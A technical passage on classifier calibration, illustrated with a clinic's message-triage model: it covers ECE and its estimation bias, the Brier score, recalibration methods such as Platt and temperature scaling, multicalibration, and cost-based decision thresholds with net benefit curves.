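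Moderate calibration is the formal definition given above, and a reliability diagram is the natural way to check it. A model can pass this check and still be wrong about particular kinds of case. Suppose 30 of the 600 messages that model C scores 0.20 come from patients writing in a second language, and 15 of those are urgent. If 105 of the other 570 are urgent, the overall frequency is still 20%, but it is 50% for the second-language patients and 18% for the rest. Strong calibration would rule this out by requiring scores to match outcomes for every combination of inputs. No test set is large enough to establish that, so Van Calster and colleagues suggest an intermediate check, which is to plot calibration separately for each important subgroup, as they do for women before and after menopause. Gopalan and Hu describe a formal version called multicalibration, which requires scores to match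 outcomes within each of a large collection of subgroups.

### Why one number is not enough

AUROC depends only on ranking, so it does not reflect any of these faults. Replacing model C's four scores with the observed frequencies would reduce its ECE on these messages to zero and leave its AUROC at 0.922. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX on the 894 women, its ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.017 while its AUROC stayed at 0.911.

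ECE has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't measure how well a model separates urgent messages from the rest. A model that scores every message 0.05 has an ECE of zero on the clinic's data, because 5% of the messages are urgent, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores are useless to the nurses. Anyone who selects models on ECE alone would prefer it to model C.

A proper scoring rule prevents this. A rule is proper if, on average, no set of scores can beat the true probabilities, and strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best value. The most familiar example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. For a message with a true probability q of being urgent and a score p, the expected squared difference is

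q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the score, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so a developer who reports any other score can expect a worse result.

Model C's Brier score is 0.0313, where lower is better. It splits into three parts. With ō for the overall frequency, 0.05,

Brier = Σ (n_k/n)(s_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)
= 0.00126 − 0.01746 + 0.0475 = 0.0313.

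The first part is miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups differ from the average, and higher resolution lowers, and so improves, the Brier score. The third depends only on how common the outcome is. Scoring every message 0.05 removes the 0.00126 of miscalibration but also the 0.01746 of resolution, so the Brier score rises to 0.0475.

Van Calster and colleagues also classify ECE as strictly proper. That seems wrong by their own definition, because a constant score can reach the same minimum of zero as the true probabilities. Their broader point about improper measures is sound, and ADNEX illustrates it. Recalibration improved its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold that clinicians often use fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

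The Brier score alone is a poor guide to calibration. Miscalibration makes up only 4% of model C's score, and the fourfold underestimate in the 0.02 group adds just 0.00036. Reviewers also cannot compare Brier scores directly across datasets, because the score depends on how common the outcome is. Nearly half the women in the ADNEX data had a malignant tumour, so giving every woman the average probability would score about 0.25. ADNEX scores 0.133, a 47% improvement on that baseline. Model C's score is much lower, at 0.0313, but improves on its own constant baseline by only 34%.

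Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a small set of results instead of a single measure: AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, a clinical utility measure such as net benefit, and a plot of how the scores are distributed among cases with and without the outcome. The published version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same four. They regard ECE as acceptable but not essential, since it does not show the nature or direction of the miscalibration. The distribution plot is easy to neglect, but for model C it would show that 120 of the 500 urgent messages have scores of 0.02 or less.

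### Where binned ECE goes wrong

Even as a summary, ECE is less reliable than its three decimal places suggest, partly because it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose the clinic's software sorts model C's messages by score and divides them into five bins of 2,000. The first four bins contain only messages scored 0.005. The last contains the rest, for which the model predicts 20 + 120 + 320 = 460 urgent messages, and 80 + 120 + 260 = 460 are urgent. If the urgent messages among those scored 0.005 are evenly spread, ECE is exactly zero. With ten bins of 1,000, it is 0.012. The results differ because the five-bin version puts an underestimate and an overestimate in the same bin, where they cancel.

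Gopalan and Hu give a more extreme case. Suppose half the messages are urgent, and a model scores every urgent one 0.501 and every other one 0.499. The exact ECE is 0.499, almost as bad as possible for scores so close to 0.50. Rounding all the scores to 0.50 would reduce it to zero. With equal-width bins, the estimate is 0.499 for an even number of bins, because a boundary at 0.50 separates the two scores, and zero for an odd number, because both fall in the middle bin. Few real models behave like this, but the example shows that a tiny change in scores can cause a large change in ECE.

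Finer bins reduce cancellation but worsen ECE's upward bias in small samples. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in either direction increase it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model sorts messages into model C's four groups and gives each group its true frequency. On 10,000 messages, its ECE would average about 0.003 from chance alone. On 500 messages, it would average about 0.012, the same as model C's true ECE. Model C would average about 0.018 on 500 messages, and a reviewer with one such sample could not reliably tell the two models apart.

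Several studies have found this bias. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with scores distributed like those of a real image classifier. With 200 cases and the usual 15 equal-width bins, the estimate was consistently well above zero. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark in which the true probabilities are known exactly, tested a related estimate of miscalibration within subgroups. Even the true probabilities had a positive estimated error at every sample size. For a language model, *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.263 on samples of 50 cases and 0.240 on samples of 500. The standard deviation between samples fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but the second figure understates the variation because the samples of 500 were all drawn from the same 771 cases and overlapped heavily.

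*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the overestimate can differ from one model to another, so the models' ranking may be wrong as well as their estimated error. Roelofs and colleagues tested this by using ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The usual ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers, while an improved estimator did so for seven.

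### Better estimates

The simplest improvement is to use bins with equal numbers of cases instead of equal widths. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tried. Equal-count bins can still hide errors through cancellation, as model C's five bins show. The number of bins also involves a trade-off, which *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes for m bins and T cases. Coarse bins cause an error of about 1/m and sampling noise causes an error of about √(m/T), so the two balance when m is near the cube root of T. Ignoring constants, that suggests about 22 bins for 10,000 cases and 8 for 500.

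A debiased estimate subtracts the part of ECE that chance would produce. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) sets out the procedure. The analyst treats the observed frequency o_k in each bin as the centre of a normal distribution with variance o_k(1 − o_k)/n_k, draws new frequencies from it many times and recalculates ECE each time. The average excess over the original ECE is the estimated bias, which the analyst subtracts. The result can fall slightly below zero for a well-calibrated model, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. A small negative value means only that the test found no miscalibration. Roelofs and colleagues also propose a method that keeps adding bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. This method had less bias than the debiased estimate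 on realistic simulated models, but more on perfectly calibrated ones.

Another approach avoids bins and tests whether the scores can be improved. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a correction to the scores on part of the test data and measures how much it helps on the rest. If the correction is poor, the estimate is too low, so on average the method gives a lower bound on the true error. It can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. All of model C's error is overconfidence, since its scores are too close to 0 (harmless) for the 0.02 group and too close to 1 (urgent) for the 0.80 group.

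Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators using the scores of 176 real classifiers. They generated new outcomes from a fitted curve so that they knew the true error, which had a median of 0.012. Most estimators that used the same cases for fitting and evaluation overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of runs, while the versions that used held-out cases did so in 13% to 34%. A held-out estimate is therefore stronger evidence that a model is miscalibrated, but weaker evidence that it is well calibrated. The practical gain was modest. For the ordinary calibration error of a two-outcome model, plain ECE with 15 equal-sized bins was statistically tied with the recommended method. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting.

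Smooth ECE avoids these jumps by replacing bins with a weighted average over neighbouring scores, so a tiny difference in score doesn't move a case into another group. The distance to calibration measures how far the scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the example with scores of 0.499 and 0.501, this distance is at most 0.001, which matches intuition much better than 0.499. For model C it is at most 0.012. Gopalan and Hu show that scores and outcomes alone do not determine this distance exactly. A third measure, the smooth calibration error, comes within a factor of two of the smallest distance consistent with the scores and outcomes.

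These measures also differ in how much data they need. According to Bairaktari and colleagues, the estimation error of the smooth calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. For binned and smooth ECE, the guaranteed rate is the cube root, so halving the error takes eight times as many. But a small smooth calibration error gives weaker assurance that decisions based on the scores will be good. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a new measure that gives the stronger assurance at nearly the faster rate. The clinic uses its scores for one decision with a known cost ratio, so I expect a good plot to matter more than the choice among these measures.

 

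A calibration plot with confidence bands shows the reviewer how large each gap is and how certain that estimate is. Van Calster and colleagues call these plots the key tool and advise against relying on a significance test, because a seriously miscalibrated model can pass in a small sample and a model with a trivial gap can fail in a very large one. Intervals around ECE need careful interpretation. After recalibration, ADNEX's ECE was 0.017 with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate. The interval came from resampling the 894 women 1,000 times. Resampling adds noise to that already in the sample, which probably raised the ECE each time.

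### How many cases a usable estimate needs

Van Calster and colleagues cite early guidance to have at least 100 to 200 cases with the rarer outcome. If 5% of messages are urgent, getting 200 urgent ones means labelling about 4,000. More specific sample-size calculations now exist for particular models, and comparing the calibration of two models often takes more data than checking one.

Simulations by Roelofs and colleagues suggest that more cases are needed. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. These figures do not apply directly to the clinic. The simulated scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas most of the clinic's scores are close to 0, where observed frequencies vary less. The simulations also measured error as a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. Measured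 that way, model C's error is 3.5% instead of 1.2%.

A reviewer can get a more relevant answer by calculating the interval for the scores that matter. With 500 test messages, model C's 0.80 group would contain about 20 messages, 13 of them urgent. The interval around 65% would run from 43% to 82%, so the reviewer could not rule out that the score of 0.80 was correct. With all 10,000 messages, the interval is 60% to 70%, which shows that the score is too high.

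Small counts also limit what the clinic can learn about a slice of its test set. The set has only 25 urgent messages from patients writing in a second language, too few for a useful reliability diagram. The clinic could still compare the predicted and observed numbers of urgent messages in this slice, but chance alone could move the observed number by about 40% in either direction.

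## Correcting scores that do not match outcomes

Model C ranks the clinic's messages well, but messages it scores 0.02 are urgent 8% of the time, and messages it scores 0.80 are urgent only 65% of the time. The developers can correct this without retraining the model by recalibrating it, which means fitting a function that turns each score into a corrected one. Recalibration needs nothing from the model except its scores, so it also works on a vendor's model that the clinic can't inspect. The developers fit the function on a calibration set, a batch of labelled messages that they used neither for training nor for the final test.

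### Four methods

Platt scaling works on the log-odds of the score, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which for a neural network is the raw output, or logit. The corrected score q satisfies

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + bz.

The developers choose a and b to minimise the average log loss over the calibration set. The loss is −ln(q) for an urgent message and −ln(1 − q) for any other. This is the same regression that tested weak calibration in the previous section, now used to correct the scores. As long as b is positive, the correction keeps the ranking of messages the same, but it can still move a message across the threshold.

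Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature T. For a model with K classes and logits z_1 to z_K, the corrected probability of class k is

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T),

and T again minimises the log loss. If two classes have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. At a temperature of 2 the gap between the logits shrinks to 1 and the probability to 0.73. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes. With two classes, the ranking of cases doesn't change either. With three or more it can. Logits of 2.8, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.89, and logits of 2, 0 and −10 give 0.88, but at a temperature of 2 these become 0.67 and 0.73. This matters if the system passes its least confident cases to a person.

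Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the observed frequency of urgent messages in that bin. Cases in the same bin become tied, and two bins can switch order if the higher one happens to contain a smaller share of urgent messages. With many classes, developers usually correct each class separately and rescale the results to add up to 1. This can change the predicted class, and Guo and colleagues found that such changes tended to reduce accuracy.

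Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps that minimise the squared difference from the outcomes. Suppose that, in a small calibration set, 6 of the 50 messages scored 0.02 are urgent (12%), but only 3 of the 30 scored 0.20 are urgent (10%). The method merges the two groups and gives both a score of 9/80, or about 0.11. For a two-class model, it can create ties between scores but never reverses their order.

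The table shows the effect of each method on model C. To keep the arithmetic simple, the same 10,000 messages are used for both fitting and measurement. Reusing them favours the flexible methods.

| | Original | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic | Ten equal-width bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 messages, 0.5% urgent | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 messages, 8% urgent | 0.02 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.08 | 0.013 |
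| 600 messages, 20% urgent | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 400 messages, 65% urgent | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ECE | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0313 | 0.0304 | 0.0309 | 0.0300 | 0.0305 |
| AUROC | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.859 |

Platt scaling (b = 0.80, a = −0.34) corrects most of the error at 0.80 but little of the error at 0.02, because no straight line in log-odds passes through all four points. Temperature scaling (T = 1.16) does worse. It can only move scores towards or away from 0.50. Here it moves them towards 0.50, and because most of the clinic's scores are far below that, the predicted number of urgent messages rises from 500 to 561. The ten bins produce a perfect ECE by giving the 8,000 messages that are rarely urgent the same score as the 1,000 that are urgent 8% of the time.

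Recalibration can also change which messages lead to a callback. After Platt scaling, the messages that used to score 0.20 score 0.19. If the clinic kept its threshold at 0.20, it would no longer call back about 600 messages, 120 of them urgent. Anyone who recalibrates a model therefore has to set its threshold again.

### How temperature scaling became the standard

Research from 2005 found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks, but in 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that this no longer held. They trained image and document classifiers on standard datasets and fitted each correction on a validation set. They then measured ECE on a test set, using 15 bins and the model's confidence in its top answer. Their best-known result is for a 110-layer ResNet, a type of image network, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

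| Correction | ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.3% |
| Vector scaling | 1.3% |
| Histogram binning | 2.7% |
| Isotonic regression | 5.0% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.5% |

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so unlike a single temperature, it can correct errors that differ between classes (*probly*, 2026). Matrix scaling lets every logit influence every class. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and the validation set had only 5,000 images, so it fitted noise. Temperature scaling was the best or close to the best method on most of the vision tasks. Guo and colleagues write that it beat all other methods on these tasks, but their results include exceptions. On a dataset of car photographs, for example, histogram binning reached a calibration error of 1.7% and temperature scaling 2.4%.

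Guo and colleagues explain why networks became more accurate but less well calibrated in terms of the log loss, which training minimises. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the prediction. On new images some confident answers are wrong, and each of those adds a large loss. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was already overfitting the log loss. Deeper and wider networks, and those trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), had higher ECE, though Guo and colleagues do not claim that these choices caused the miscalibration.

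*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no general trend for more accurate models to be worse calibrated. Many readers had inferred such a trend from the earlier paper. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, two designs without the convolutions used in a ResNet, were among the most accurate and best calibrated models, both before and after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models had slightly higher ECE but made fewer errors. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. For one ResNet-based model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with both 1.3 million and 300 million pretraining images.

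Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most for calibration, though they did not isolate its effect. Among the ResNet-based models, the number of bins used to compute ECE determined whether more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated.

### The limits of temperature scaling

Recent work explains when one parameter is too few. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, consider a very simple case, a logistic regression applied to two classes whose inputs are normally distributed. If the two classes differ in spread, the right correction contains a squared term,

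ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + bz + cz²,

which neither Platt nor temperature scaling can supply. In 1,365 experiments on tabular data with several classes, they ranked the methods by log loss, and temperature scaling was the only one statistically indistinguishable from no correction at all.

The same paper shows that matrix scaling failed in 2017 because it overfitted. Berta and colleagues add penalties that keep its parameters small when calibration data are scarce. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, unpenalised matrix scaling raised the log loss by about 35, while the penalised version reduced it by 0.608. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, did almost as well on this network, reducing it by 0.602. They also found that the original 2017 code for temperature scaling often failed to find the best temperature, though this has since been fixed. A reviewer who sees temperature scaling make scores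 worse should check the software first.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes a predicted class. They also describe how it can fail on small samples. If the model makes no errors on the calibration set, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fitted model gives every predicted class a probability of 1. A model that is 99% accurate has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 cases. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, so the correction can never make the model more confident.

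### Choosing a method

A reliability diagram with log-odds on both axes shows which correction the scores need. If the points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal, only the general level is wrong, and fitting the intercept a is enough. This was roughly the case for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model in the previous section. If the line has the wrong slope, Platt scaling can correct it, and temperature scaling is enough if the line also passes through the point where both probabilities are 0.50. A smooth bend, like model C's, needs a squared term or a spline (a flexible smooth curve). With a squared term, the extremes should be checked because the curve can turn back there and reverse the ranking.

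The amount of data limits how much of the shape the developers can correct. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) notes that isotonic regression is more flexible but varies more from sample to sample when the calibration set is small. With 500 calibration messages, the clinic would have about 50 scored 0.02, of which about 4 would be urgent. The 95% interval for the true frequency of urgent messages at that score would run from 3% to 19%. With 5,000 calibration messages, it would run from 6% to 11%. On the smaller set, I would trust only a correction with one or two parameters.

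*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. For two-class models, the three best methods on average were a logistic correction with a squared term, Platt scaling applied to log-odds, and beta calibration (a close relative of Platt scaling), followed by a spline. Binning methods scored well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score. In 832 experiments with classical tabular models, no method consistently improved on the original scores, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that a correction is needed. The benchmark used default settings and included no language models.

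### Testing the correction

Isotonic regression reproduces the observed frequencies in its own calibration set, so its ECE there is zero even if it does badly on new messages. The clinic therefore needs separate sets of messages for training, calibration and testing, with each patient's messages in only one set. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) says that the calibration data must be representative, and that a small set may give a guarantee too weak to be meaningful. If labeled messages are scarce, the developers can split them into five parts, fit the correction on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

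Berta and colleagues recommend judging a correction by how much it lowers the Brier score on the test set. The correction uses only the model's score, so it can't add information about the message, and any improvement beyond sampling noise must come from better calibration. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also accounts for any loss of resolution. For model C, isotonic regression lowers the Brier score by 0.0013 and the ten bins lower it by 0.0008.

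### When the data change

A correction fitted on last year's messages may not work on this year's. Ovadia and colleagues studied this problem in 2019. According to a summary by Minderer and colleagues, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data became less like the training data, and methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not necessarily improve it on unfamiliar data.

Minderer and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models. They fitted the temperature on ordinary photographs and applied it to ones with blur, pixelation and other damage at five levels of severity. Calibration generally worsened with severity, but more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, and larger models stayed better calibrated than smaller ones. The models that were best calibrated on ordinary photographs also tended to be best calibrated on drawings and deliberately difficult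 images. Good calibration on familiar data is therefore a reason to prefer one model to another, but these results don't show that a particular correction will still work if a clinic's messages change.

One kind of change has an exact correction. Suppose urgent messages look the same as before, and so do the others, but the share of urgent messages rises from π to π′. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a message is urgent are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the message. Only the prior odds have changed, so

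q / (1 − q) = s / (1 − s) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

This correction adds a constant to every score on the log-odds scale, which leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. If the share of urgent messages doubles from 5% to 10%, the correction multiplies the odds for every message by 19/9, or about 2.1. A calibrated score of 0.20 becomes 0.35, and one of 0.65 becomes 0.80. Without the correction, more than a third of the messages that a nurse sees marked "one in five" would be urgent.

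The formula also corrects scores from a model trained on an artificially balanced dataset. If the developers trained the model on equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent messages, but 5% of real messages are urgent, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a probability of 0.05.

The formula's assumption can fail if an epidemic brings a new kind of urgent message, because urgent messages then no longer look as they did. The clinic may also take on more seriously ill patients, whose messages the model already scores correctly. The share of urgent messages then rises while the scores stay calibrated, and applying the formula would miscalibrate them. To tell these cases apart, the clinic must label recent messages and compare scores with outcomes. It needs those labels anyway to estimate π′. If 40 of 400 recent messages are urgent, the interval for π′ is 7% to 13%, and the corrected value of a 0.20 score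 could be between 0.28 and 0.42.

### Calibration within groups

A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for some patients. In the previous section's example, 20% of the messages that model C scored 0.20 were urgent, but among those from second-language patients, 50% were. None of the four methods can correct this, because they give all messages with the same original score the same corrected score.

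Multicalibration, the subgroup requirement from the previous section, would rule this out. In a common formal version, which allows groups to overlap, a model f is α-multicalibrated if, for every group G in a chosen collection and every range of scores I,

|E[1(X in G and f(X) in I) × (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α,

where the indicator 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced the idea, proved that such a model exists for any collection of large groups and need be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

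A limit on error averaged over all messages can miss large errors in small groups. Of the 30 second-language messages scored 0.20, 15 are urgent, but the model predicts 6. Spread over 10,000 messages, the excess of 9 is 0.0009, so a model could meet a limit of α = 0.001 and still be 30 percentage points out for these patients. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) therefore scales the limit to the variation expected by chance within each group. Chance would typically move the count of 6 by about 2, so an excess of 9 is much larger than chance would usually produce.

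The original algorithm searches for a group and score range where scores do not match outcomes, shifts those scores, and repeats until it finds no more mismatches. Unlike Platt scaling, it uses information about the patient as well as the score, so it can change how patients are ranked.

The evidence on whether multicalibration beats simple recalibration is mixed. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and text data, with 10 to 20 groups per dataset. For simple neural networks on tabular data, the algorithms did not reduce the calibration error of the worst group. They did help models that were already poorly calibrated, and large image and language models. They needed extensive tuning and worked best with plenty of data. Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which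 have no settings to tune, sometimes did nearly as well. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the multicalibration algorithms' repeated rounding of scores to a fixed set of values.

Results from Meta are more favourable. The method of Tax and colleagues needs a list of patient features instead of a list of groups. It trains decision trees on those features and the current score to predict the remaining error, repeats this for several rounds, and stops when the loss on validation data no longer falls. On 11 public datasets, it reduced their measure of multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. Meta also tested it on 27 models in live use that already had Platt scaling. In randomised comparisons, it did significantly better on 24. On a second platform, ECE improved for 86% of 120 models.

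Better calibration is probably only part of these gains. The public tests started from a logistic regression, which decision trees can often improve on, and for two of the live models a measure of ranking quality rose by 24% and 33%. In effect, the correction was further training on more data. But in the worst tenth of models on the second platform, ECE rose by at least 8% in one period and 26% in another. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the failures to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. They also warn that the safeguard against doing harm may fail if the data drift after release.

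The clinic has far less data than Meta. With 25 urgent second-language messages, it can't support a search over many groups, but it could add one term to Platt scaling,

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + bz + d × (1 if second language, 0 if not),

and estimate d from all 500 second-language messages. This would correct the general level of their scores. It would not make the model better at telling which of those patients need help that day.

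## Setting the decision threshold

With recalibrated scores, the clinic can estimate how likely each message is to be urgent. Which messages deserve a callback also depends on the consequences of missing an urgent message and of calling back about a non-urgent one.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a message has probability p of being urgent. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a needless callback, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, here a missed urgent message. Calling back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving the message in the queue has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Calling is cheaper when

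(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which means p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless callback, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The provisional threshold of 0.20 in the first example would be right only if a miss were four times as bad. The formula doesn't include how common urgent messages are. If their share doubles, the clinic may have to correct the scores, but the threshold stays at 0.05.

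Flores and colleagues prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the model is calibrated. Model C, which gives scores of 0.005, 0.02, 0.20 and 0.80, is not calibrated. At a threshold of 0.05, the nurses call back the 1,000 messages scored 0.20 or 0.80. They make 620 needless callbacks and miss 120 urgent messages, for a total cost of 2,900 units and an accuracy of 92.6%. If the developers replace each score with the observed frequency, the score for another 1,000 messages rises from 0.02 to 0.08, so the nurses call those back too. Needless callbacks rise to 1,540 and misses fall to 40. The cost falls to 2,300 units, even though accuracy falls to 84.2%.

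The entire saving of 600 units comes from the 0.02 group. Correcting 0.80 to 0.65 changes no decision because both are above the 0.05 threshold, although that error contributes as much to ECE as the error in the 0.02 group.

The recalibration method also matters more here than it seemed to in the previous section, because only isotonic regression changes any decision at this threshold. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and histogram binning all leave the 0.02 group below 0.05, so those messages still wait and the cost stays at 2,900 units.

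The developers could get the same result without changing the scores by trying every threshold on labelled messages and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Any threshold above 0.005 and up to 0.02 gives a cost of 2,300 units. Flores and colleagues cite theoretical and empirical work showing that this search amounts to recalibrating the model. But the threshold it finds is suited to only one cost ratio. If the clinic later decides that a miss costs 9 units, the developers have to search again, whereas with recalibrated scores they would move the threshold to 0.10. The scores on the screen would also still be uncalibrated, so a nurse who sees 0.02 would wrongly read it as a one-in-fifty chance.

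### Asking experts for the costs

Many clinicians can say how many needless interventions they would accept to treat one more patient who needs treatment. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* illustrates this with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Its usual threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5% they would accept 19 needless operations per cancer treated, and at 40% three for every two cancers treated.

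The range is wide partly because the harms differ between patients, health systems and clinicians, so a release team can check performance across the whole range. It also has to check calibration within it. ADNEX's probabilities were too low in the test described earlier, where a stated 10% corresponded to about 20%. A surgeon who applied the usual 10% threshold to those scores would in effect accept four needless operations per cancer at the margin, instead of nine.

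### Thresholds that ignore costs

The table compares four policies for model C. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and the Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| Messages called back | Needless callbacks | Urgent messages missed | Accuracy | F1 | Youden index | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.80 | 140 | 240 | 96.2% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 4,700 |
| Scored 0.20 or more | 620 | 120 | 92.6% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 2,900 |
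| Scored 0.02 or more | 1,540 | 40 | 84.2% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 2,300 |
| All | 9,500 | 0 | 5.0% | 0.10 | 0 | 9,500 |

The first row shows what the clinic would get at a threshold of 0.50, a common default. That threshold is right only when the two errors cost the same. Here it has the highest accuracy and F1 of the four policies, but twice the cost of the cheapest. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) reports the same problem with F1 in a cancer-detection example. F1 was highest for a test with greater specificity, although a missed cancer can be fatal and the harm from a false positive was a biopsy.

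Developers also often choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and implies that the best threshold is the prevalence. In the clinic, this method gives the policy with the lowest cost, but only because the prevalence and the cost-based threshold are both 5%. If staff read the ordinary queue within the hour, so that a miss cost 3 units, the threshold should be 0.25. Maximising the index would still mean calling back 2,000 patients, at a cost of 1,660 units. Calling no one would cost 1,500 units, and calling only the 0.80 group would cost 860.

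### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit expresses the same trade-off as a gain. At threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

The weight t / (1 − t) is the harm of a false positive relative to that of a false negative, which is 1/19 at a threshold of 0.05. Recalibration raises Model C's net benefit from 0.0347 to 0.0379, a gain equivalent to catching 32 more urgent messages per 10,000 with no extra needless callbacks. At a fixed threshold, ranking models by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by the total harm from their errors, least harmful first. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the prevalence minus regret / (1 − t), with regret defined as before.

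A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with reference lines for acting on every case and on none. A model is worth using only at thresholds where its curve is above both lines. *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts* (Millard and Flach, 2025) suggests adding the curve the model would have if perfectly calibrated, to show how much recalibration alone could gain. These are some points on the curves for model C.

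| Threshold | Stated scores | Recalibrated scores | Call everyone | Call no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 0.0404 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0347 | 0.0379 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.0311 | 0.0311 | −0.0556 | 0 |
| 0.70 | −0.0067 | 0 | −2.17 | 0 |

The first two curves differ only at thresholds from 0.02 to 0.08 and from 0.65 to 0.80, where a stated score and the true frequency fall on opposite sides of the threshold. At 0.70, acting on the stated scores is worse than calling no one.

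Differences in net benefit between models are not comparable across thresholds. Millard and Flach give an example with 100 cases, half of them positive. At a threshold of 0.1, one model catches ten more positives than another. At 0.9, it raises ten fewer false alarms. If the losses from a missed positive and a false alarm always add up to the same total, these improvements are worth the same, yet the gain in net benefit is 0.10 at the first threshold and 0.90 at the second. They recommend a Brier curve, which plots twice the regret and makes such differences comparable. At any single threshold, the same model is better on both the Brier curve and the net benefit curve. The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score.

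### The dispute over the Brier score

That connection is central to a disagreement about how to compare models. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) consider a disease that affects 20% of patients, is fatal if missed and is easy to treat. One test for it has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and another has 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

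| | Sensitive test | Specific test | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.410 | 0.140 | 0.800 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.169 | 0.098 | 0.158 |

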